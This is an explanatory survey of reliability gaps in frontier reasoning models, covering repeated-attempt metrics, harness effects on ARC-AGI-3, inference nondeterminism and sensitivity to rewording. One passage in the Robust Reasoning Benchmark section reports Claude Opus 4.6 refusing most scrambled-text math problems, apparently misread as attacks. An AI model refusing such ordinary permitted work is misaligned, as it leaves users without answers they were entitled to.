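# Reliability gaps and brittleness in frontier AI reasoning systems

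## What a reasoning system is and how it is scored

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The best ones solve problems at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students, but they often misread clocks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, includes both results. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model in March 2026 was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

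The comparison is weaker than it appears because it combines results from two systems. Gemini Deep Think won the medal, but the clock score is from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its high setting. Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.2% on the clocks. The survey also gives two figures for GPT-5.4's clock score, 50.1% in the list of highlights and 50.6% in the chapter itself. If the score is a count over ClockBench's 180 clocks, 50.6% is more likely to be correct, since 91 out of 180 is 50.6% and no whole number of clocks gives 50.1%.

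Newer models read clocks better, but still worse than people. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, the best of eleven models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, against 89.1% for five people. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that a year later the leader was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, with 66.7% against 90.7% for people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the same model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in graph theory. If OpenAI's claim about its own product holds, a single model can settle a research question and still misread one clock in three.

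Some of the misses are due to the difficulty of the test. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Safar built the clock faces from scratch to avoid overlap with training data, in 36 designs that mix Roman and Arabic numerals and different orientations. A model must also judge whether the hands show a possible time. This is harder than reading an ordinary clock, which is probably why people miss a tenth of the test. But their median error was three minutes, while Stanford HAI gives medians of about one to three hours for the models. Models also do much worse than people on other simple visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of elementary visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, the best of six models solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%.

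### From tokens to answers

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for each token of the answer.

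How random the draws are depends on a setting called temperature. If token *i* has score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the first token's probability rises to about 87%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

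An unlucky draw can affect more than one token, because every later token depends on the text before it. If a model writes "carry the 2" in a sum where it should have carried a 3, it will continue from the 2 unless it goes back and checks. This is the simplest reason a model can answer a question correctly on one attempt (one independent run on the task) and wrongly on the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of that variation but does not make the model more accurate. A model that misreads a clock at temperature zero will tend to misread it the same way again.

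Models first learn by predicting the next token across a large body of text. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards successful attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was trained with a version called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. A program checks each answer against fixed rules, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is correct, and compares the answers within the group. Training then makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less probable.

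When the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer despite a false step receives the same reward as a sound one. The model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt in the group succeeds or every attempt fails, because no attempt is better than the rest. The method also requires answers that a program can check, so it suits mathematics and programming better than many other tasks people give these systems.

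Developers usually offer a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model may write while working out an answer. Many systems can also use tools. The model writes a command, outside software runs it, and the result comes back as more text. For example, a model can write a short program to do a long multiplication instead of working through the digits. More tool use does not necessarily mean better answers. On Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a set of 161 questions about scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

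### Benchmarks and accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with answers that someone, or some program, can check. Accuracy is the share that a model gets right. If a single attempt at task *i* succeeds with probability *p*, then accuracy over *N* tasks is an estimate of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

which papers call pass@1. An average of this kind hides how the probabilities spread over the tasks. A model that scores 50% on 180 clocks might read the same 90 faces correctly every time and the other 90 never. Or every face might be a coin toss. The expected score is the same and the two models would be very different to live with: with the coin-tossing one, three readings of the same clock all come out right only one time in eight.

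Repeating the tasks shows the difference. Artificial Analysis gave each model every VIALS-AA question three times. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November 2026, answered 103 of the 161 questions correctly on all three attempts. That is 64%, the same as its headline score, so the headline score appears to count a question only when every attempt succeeds. Papers call this strict measure pass^k, and they call the measure that requires only one success pass@k. Artificial Analysis found the models much closer together on pass@k.

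Few benchmarks are designed mainly to test models repeatedly. One that is, Humanity's First Exam, was launched by Google in November 2026 to measure whether models answer 544 elementary prompts, and slight variations on them, correctly every time, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

Faults in a benchmark also distort its scores. If the answer key is wrong, a right answer counts as a failure, and if test questions have leaked into the training data, a model can score well from memory. Stanford HAI reports that between 2% and 42% of questions are invalid on nine widely used benchmarks, with the highest rate on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The rates over whole benchmarks could be far lower, because the chart behind these figures labels them "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that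 a detection method ranks as most suspect.

### The harness

Every model is tested through a harness, the software that supplies its tools, its memory and the format of the task. Changing the harness can affect a score more than switching to a new generation of model. The best example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. Human testers could solve all of the games. The score measures efficiency by comparing how many moves a model needs with how many people need, so a player can finish a game and still score poorly. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

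OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Buntz (2026) reported both figures on September 3 in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next.

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it has written for itself. OpenAI's engineers examined this harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it, and found two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves from the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses a conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and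 deploys them with the same setup in ChatGPT. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has Astra's scores at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
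| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each headline number is the best of six results, and the two come from different effort settings. At max effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Effort hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal with the standard harness, though scores there don't rise steadily with effort, since Astra did worse at low effort than with none. The max run was also the cheapest on the standard harness, at $26,098 compared with $49,791 for no reasoning, presumably because a model wastes fewer moves once it has figured out a game.

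ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness to rely on. OpenAI, which benefits from the higher score, recommends testing models with the settings it ships, arguing that a generic harness measures hidden choices along with the model. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because its staff believe a future general intelligence should cope under such conditions. The adapter score seems the better guide to what Astra can do in use, since the products also keep the reasoning, but it isn't suitable for ranking Astra against a model that ran without the adapter.

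The comparison that spread in September set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though only the second score came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the comparison too. The fair comparison, with both models on the standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump for two months. As of late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in a single column without naming a harness. The same column lists three models from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with scores between 97% and 100%.

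In another test, Astra could run its own code. For one maze-like game, it wrote a navigation program, then more programs for combat and for moving patrols. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A report that a model "fails" at something is incomplete unless it names the harness, the effort setting and the tools.

### Five meanings of "unreliable"

Capability is what a system can do in at least some attempts. Reliability is how dependably it does what it is capable of across attempts, wordings and conditions. People call a system unreliable for at least five different reasons, and a system can have one of these faults without the others.

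- It is inconsistent if repeated attempts at the identical task end differently: it adds up a restaurant bill correctly on Monday and, from the same photograph, gets another total on Tuesday.
- It is brittle if its accuracy drops sharply when the presentation of a task changes and the difficulty does not, as when it splits the bill correctly until someone mentions that the waiter's name was Tom.
- Its ability is uneven if its successes and failures do not follow the human order of difficulty, so that it drafts a sound commercial lease and then miscounts the chairs in a photograph of the room.
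- It fails over length if it can do every step on its own and still goes wrong somewhere in a long job, like a year of household accounts that is correct through August and then carries one misread receipt into every later balance.
- It is unpredictable if neither its user nor its own stated confidence can pick out the bad answers in advance: it lists ten train connections in the same assured tone, and one of the trains does not exist.

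## Consistency over repeated attempts

To measure consistency, researchers run every task several times from the same starting point and count the successes. Suppose again that a model solves task *i* with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and that one attempt has no influence on the next. Pass@1 is then the average of the $p_i$ over all *N* tasks, and the two measures for repeated attempts are

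$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_i^k$$

Pass@k requires only one success in *k* attempts. It suits programming, where a developer can test ten candidate programs and keep the one that works. Pass^k requires all *k* attempts to succeed, which is closer to what an airline needs from an agent (a model that acts through tools) that handles the same refund request repeatedly throughout the day.

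Nobody can observe $p_i$ directly. A tester only has *n* attempts at a task, of which *c* succeeded. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give unbiased estimates for each task, which the tester then averages over all tasks:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of possible groups of *k* attempts out of *n*. The pass^k formula gives the share of those groups in which every attempt succeeded. The pass@k formula subtracts from 1 the share in which every attempt failed.

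Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates the probability that *k* attempts all succeed. With five attempts, four successes and *k* = 2, it gives 0.8² = 0.64. The unbiased value is 0.60, because five attempts make ten pairs and six of them contain two successes. Squaring gives a higher value because it also pairs each attempt with itself. It counts 16 double successes among 25 ordered pairs, but four of those are a single success counted twice. Removing the five self-pairs leaves 12 of 20, or 0.60. The equivalent shortcut for pass@k gives an underestimate, 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, while the formula gives 1 because no pair contains two failures.

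Both formulas apply only when attempts don't affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this requires earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If an agent cancels a booking on its first attempt, the tester has to restore the booking before the second.

### Two models with the same average

Model A succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Model B always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

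| | pass@1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Two models can get the same score on an ordinary benchmark but fail in different ways. Model A can do every task but fails a random tenth of its attempts. A user who can recognise a right answer can ask A again, and taking a vote over several attempts would also help. Neither method helps with model B, which gets the same tasks wrong however often it tries. But a user who learns which tasks those are can give them to a person and let B do the rest unsupervised, which isn't possible with A because its failures are random.

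Pass^k is the probability that a model succeeds on all *k* attempts. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when the success rate varies, pass^k is at least the average rate to the power *k*. Pass^k also can't exceed the average, because a model can't succeed four times in a row more often than it succeeds once. An average of 0.9 therefore leaves pass^4 anywhere between 0.656 and 0.9, and finding the actual value requires repeated attempts.

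Real agents seem to be consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), three models attempted 200 customer-service tasks 50 times each. GPT-5-mini had both successes and failures on 123 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking on 111 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94. On the remaining tasks, each model either succeeded every time or failed every time. This is a loose standard for inconsistency, since a model that solves a task 98% of the time has about a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts. The 200 tasks were also selected from a set of 278 using a screening run with the Qwen model, so the proportions may not hold for the full set.

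### A score for consistency alone

Pass^k mixes consistency with accuracy. A weak agent gets a low pass^k even if it fails the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses an outcome-consistency score meant to be independent of how good the agent is. The score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks, where *p* is the share of successful attempts at a task.

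The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), which has a maximum of ¼ when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing the variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. Model A gets 0.64 and model B gets 1.

An agent that fails every attempt at every task also gets a perfect score, since *p* = 0 and (−1)² = 1. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten gets 0.64, the same as model A. The score leaves out accuracy by design, so it is of little use unless accuracy is reported with it. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses a different measure, pass^k divided by pass@1. With *k* = 3, model A gets 0.81 and model B gets 1. The ratio is undefined for the agent that always fails, because both terms are zero.

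Running only a few attempts per task also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Five attempts can't split evenly between success and failure, so an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 on their score instead of 0. An early preprint of the paper also contained a mistake in the calculation, so figures from different versions may not be comparable. The formula above is the corrected one.

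### Why the same question gets different answers

The obvious source of variation is sampling, the random draw of each token, which a temperature of zero removes. Yet Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could and still found low outcome consistency in all 15 of their models. (Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so for those models ordinary sampling may be part of the explanation.)

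Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains the variation that remains. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Running a language model involves a huge number of such sums. A different order usually changes the scores of the tokens only slightly, but when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a slight change is enough to swap them, and the model then continues the answer from a different token.

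The order changes between two identical requests because of batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers instead blamed the parallel processors inside a graphics chip, which might finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on such a chip, gives exactly the same result every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a widely used program for running models, agrees that batch size is the largest source of the variation.

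Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of them 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all thousand answers were the same. The change also made generation slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a thousand short outputs took 42 seconds instead of 26.

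The experiment counts different texts, which can be equally correct, as both birthplaces are, so it doesn't measure how often batching turns a right answer into a wrong one. Removing the variation would also inflate a model's consistency scores. If every attempt at a task is identical, each $p_i$ is 0 or 1, so pass^k equals pass@1 and the outcome-consistency score is perfect, but the average can stay the same. Model A would then look like model B, with chance details of rounding and phrasing determining which tasks it fails.

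Agents have further sources of variation, since they deal with customers and outside software. Their results can also vary with the company that hosts the model. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page tracks repeated runs of the same airline tasks on different hosts, and OpenRouter uses the results to decide where to send its customers' requests.

### From τ-bench to current agents

Pass^k comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), which Yao and colleagues built at the company Sierra in 2024. Programmers already used pass@k, but it made little sense for customer service, where an agent usually gets one chance with each customer. In τ-bench, one language model plays a customer and another plays the agent, which has a rulebook and tools for changing a database. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but if only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves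 the most money. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent has told the customer everything she needed to know.

The best agent of the time, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had the same chance of success on every task, like model A, and 61% if it had been like model B. Most of the randomness came from the customer, because Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the customer at temperature 1. The result therefore also reflects how well the agent handled small changes in the same customer's wording.

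Sierra has since added harder settings. In March, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced 97 banking tasks for which the agent must find the rules, and even some of its tools, in about 700 documents. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort had the best pass^4, 13.40%, with a pass@1 of 24.74% in the same set-up. If each task was attempted four times, which fits these percentages, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 96 of 388 attempts. It solved 13 tasks all four times, which accounts for 52 of the successes. The other 44 came from between 15 and 44 tasks that it solved only some of the time, so it failed at least 40 tasks on every attempt.

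Search was only part of the difficulty. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models the necessary documents, the best performer, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a pass@1 of 39.69% and a pass^4 of 26.80%.

Newer models have about doubled the best average score on the banking tasks. At the start of December 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. The ranking gives one score per model and no pass^4, so it is still unclear how much of the gain reflects better consistency.

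When the average is close to 100%, pass^3 must be high too. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated the airline, retail and telecom tasks into Japanese and ran current models three times on each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 99.4% on telecom, where customers need help with their phones. If the attempts are independent, its pass^3 there can't be much below 98%. On retail it averaged 84.5%, so its pass^3 could be anything from 60% to 84.5%.

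Yano and colleagues also found faults in the English original that directly affect measurements of consistency. About 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions don't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent can match the answer key only by luck, and even a perfect agent would look inconsistent. On the six airline tasks that they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% in the original and 77.8% in the Japanese version. The scoring software also discarded attempts in which a model kept returning empty replies, instead of counting them as failures. Correcting this lowered the small model Qwen3.5-4B's score on airline tasks from 93.3% to 28.7%, but it makes little difference for strong models, which rarely return empty replies.

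Other benchmarks show the same gap with late-2026 models. On 48 data-analysis tasks from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 at least once in three attempts (a pass@3 of 0.542) but only 15 all three times (a pass^3 of 0.312). It failed all three attempts at each of another 18 tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanity's First Exam* that the top five models score 96% to 98% on single attempts at elementary questions but average 85.8% on a pass^4 over families of related prompts.

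### How many attempts and how many tasks

Most of these benchmarks are small, and their scores are less exact than the decimals suggest. Take GPT-5.2's pass^4 on the banking tasks, 13 out of 97. If the 97 tasks are a random sample of the requests that a bank might get, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.134\times 0.866}{97}}\approx 0.035$$

A 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from 6.6% to 20.2%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate when the counts are small, gives 8.0% to 21.6%. By either method, the true figure could plausibly be one and a half times the published one. For a pass^k near 50%, a margin of plus or minus five points requires about 385 tasks. With the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the margin is about 14 points.

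More attempts can't always make up for too few tasks. With *n* attempts at each of *N* tasks, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{N}+\frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nN}$$

The left-hand term comes from the choice of tasks, so extra attempts do not change it. Suppose models A and B each take a test of 100 tasks. With one attempt per task, both have a standard error of 3 points. Four attempts per task reduce A's standard error to 1.5 points but leave B's at 3, because repeating B's tasks produces no new information.

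GPT-5.2's attempts at the same banking task tended to have the same result, so treating all 388 attempts as independent understates the standard error of its 24.74% average. That method gives 2.2 points, but the counts worked out above give between 3.2 and 4.0. The top three models on Artificial Analysis' ranking are 0.8 points apart, less than a single task out of 97, so their order means very little.

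A handful of attempts also gives limited evidence about any one task. A model that solves a task only half the time will still succeed in four out of four attempts one time in 16. After four successes in four attempts, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 47%. To show with the same confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester would need 299 successes in a row. Few benchmarks run close to that many attempts per task, so a pass^4 of 100% on a task is weak evidence that the agent can do it every day for a year.

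Comparing two versions of an agent takes less data if both attempt the same tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares agents that operate a computer this way. A task counts as consistently solved if every attempt succeeds, and McNemar's test then uses only the tasks whose status differs between the two versions. Suppose a new version gains ten consistently solved tasks and loses two. If the change had no real effect, gains and losses would be equally probable, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

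## Sensitivity to how a problem is worded

A sound reasoner should do equally well on two versions of a problem that need the same reasoning. Suppose a model solves problem $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and a reworded version $x'$ with probability $p(x')$. The model is brittle if $p(x')$ is far below $p(x)$ even though the difficulty and the method of solution haven't changed.

Because the definition compares probabilities, one attempt at each version is weak evidence. A model that solves each version 90% of the time will, by chance, solve exactly one of them in 18% of pairs. Averages can also hide brittleness, since a rewording that helps with some problems and hurts with others may leave the overall score unchanged.

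### Kinds of perturbation

In practice, most changes to a problem's text alter something besides the wording.

| Perturbation | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How many are left?" becomes "What number remains?" | An ambiguity may appear or disappear |
| New names or numbers | Tom's 12 apples become Mei's 47 | The arithmetic, or whether a shortcut works |
| Irrelevant clause | "Five of the apples were green" | The length, and a reader may think the clause matters |
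| Reordering | The same facts in a different order | Which facts stand next to each other |
| Typos and stray characters | "How mnay apples" | A necessary word may become unreadable |
| Unusual encoding | The text runs backwards | Decoding becomes an additional task |

Changing the numbers in a problem can also make the answer key wrong. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents olympiad problems as templates, with blanks for the numbers and a short program that computes the answer. Its printed example asks for a length in a triangle as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and the answer is *m* + *n*. The program only considers denominators below 1,000. With sides BC = 11, CA = 13 and AB = 4, which satisfy the printed constraints, the length is 3388/2505, so the right answer is 5893, which the program can't return. Unless the organisers screen out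 such cases elsewhere, a model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong.

### GSM-Symbolic and the Alice problems

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the school-level word problems in GSM8K into templates that a program could use to generate new versions. Accuracy varied substantially between versions of the same problem. The researchers also added clauses that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. Adding one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

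That figure is for the worst case. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* that the test doesn't show that strong models break down on simple questions, because GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled the templated problems well.

Later models also seem to handle irrelevant text well. Golsefid added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98.0% on the originals to 96.6%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 94.3% to 94.7%, and the older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3%. The scores with added text give more weight to larger changes. This test was probably easier than Mirzadeh's, because Golsefid kept only sentences that a language model had judged irrelevant, while Mirzadeh's clauses looked relevant. The problems had also been public since 2021.

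Nezhurina and colleagues' own test, first posted in 2024, uses a much simpler problem. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the task is to find how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. For example, if she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven. The team wrote four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt style.

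GPT-4o averaged 58.9% correct, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. Most other models scored well below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer. Accuracy also varied widely between versions of the problem. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one version and almost always right on another. With 60 attempts at each version, the standard error is at most 6.5 points, so chance can't explain a difference this large.

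Nezhurina and colleagues also kept the opening sentence but asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer. Models that had failed the original question mostly succeeded, and the swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, recognise Alice as a girl and add one, but they couldn't reliably count sisters from the brother's perspective. The control doesn't explain why success at that step depended on the numbers.

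Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in June 2024, a month after the problem became public, and solved all four versions almost every time. But it did badly on an unpublished, related problem about both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original problem had leaked into the model's training data. To test whether a leak could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near-perfect on most versions of that problem, but it still failed the related one.

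The tests of reasoning models used newer problems, including one about friends instead of siblings, with an extra sentence to prevent ambiguity. The results had little relation to the models' scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |
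| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |

The distilled models are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The Qwen model's 0.3% isn't evidence of sensitivity to the numbers, because the model failed almost every attempt regardless of the numbers used. Most of the other reasoning models did much better on some versions than on others. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, reports the same result for distilled models, although they clearly beat conventional models on average.

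OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly between versions and averaged above 70% on the newer problems. The strongest reasoning models had therefore closed much of the gap by early 2025, unless these problems had also leaked. The closest evidence for late 2026 is the gap on Humanity's First Exam between scores on single prompts and scores on families of four related prompts. Independent errors alone would lower the top five models' scores to between 85% and 92% on the families. Their actual average is 85.8%, so wording may have little to do with the gap.

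### The Robust Reasoning Benchmark

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, kept the numbers and logic of each problem and changed only the text. They applied 13 transformations to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, all of which a program can reverse exactly:

- Three substitute words. One puts "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives, another swaps words for their opposites, and another wraps them in meaningless labels, so that "number" becomes "2(number)".
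- Three mix two problems together, alternating by line, by word or by character. The model has to solve only the first problem.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the characters within each word.
- Four arrange the text in a grid. It zigzags across several rows (the rail fence cipher), runs around the edge of a rectangle, or snakes back and forth along the rows or up and down the columns.

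Each prompt stated the rule in plain English and told the model to restore the text before solving the problem, except in the case of doubled negations, which need no explanation. Golikov and colleagues gave three commercial models eight attempts at each problem and gave five open-weight models, which anyone can download, sixteen attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53% (54% in the paper's abstract). Word substitutions did relatively little damage to any model. Scrambling individual characters, which breaks up familiar tokens, produced the worst results. Qwen3-30B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell to 0% on the rail fence cipher and on problems mixed character by character. Even Gemini scored only 65% on the 2024 problems when the text snaked down the columns,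 compared with 99% when it snaked along the rows.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as Nemotron-7B, but for a different reason. It refused most prompts that involved rearranging characters, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a model solves 95% of the plain problems. If it refuses 55% of the transformed ones and solves the rest as well as before, its score falls 52 points, to about 43%, with no loss of reasoning ability.

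Golikov and colleagues attribute Claude's drop to refusals, and guess that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. But excluding the refusals wouldn't settle how well Claude reasons, because the prompts it answered were mostly the easier transformations. Its 52% fairly measures how often a user would have gone without an answer, but the benchmark can't show whether Claude would have solved the problems it refused.

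Golikov and colleagues cut answers off at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, which complicates the open-weight results. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle task and scored 0%, so many of its attempts may have been cut off. But the limit can't explain Qwen3-30B's 1% on the column task, where it averaged 13,000 tokens. At that average, at most 41% of its attempts could have reached the limit, so it must have finished most of them and got them wrong.

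Decoding is also extra work, and Golikov and colleagues measured only the combined result of decoding and solving. If a model restores the text correctly 20% of the time and then solves 90% of what it restores, it scores 18%, and nearly all of the loss comes from decoding. High scores are therefore easier to interpret than low ones, which could come from failure at either step. GPT-5.4 must have both decoded and solved nearly everything it could solve before. Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they didn't test any people.

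### Typos, padding and clause order

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied everyday changes such as typos to eight existing benchmarks. The table gives the average loss in percentage points on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. "Padding" means stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and "additions" means extra text such as emotional phrases.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
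|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding hurt the small Llama model far more than the commercial ones, but word-level changes hurt all four models about equally. Paraphrases were mostly harmless, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote them and its standard phrasing made the questions easier.

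These losses probably overstate the effect of a typical change. Each is the loss from the most damaging change in its group, and Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once. The worst of several noisy scores will tend to be low even if none of the changes has any effect. Noise also affects their finding that a single perturbation reordered the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of those models had similar scores to begin with, so repeating the test with the original wording might have reordered them too.

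Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If $p_i$ is the share of wordings for which the model answers question *i* correctly, and $\bar p$ is its average over all questions, then on one benchmark that share is

$$\Pi=\frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

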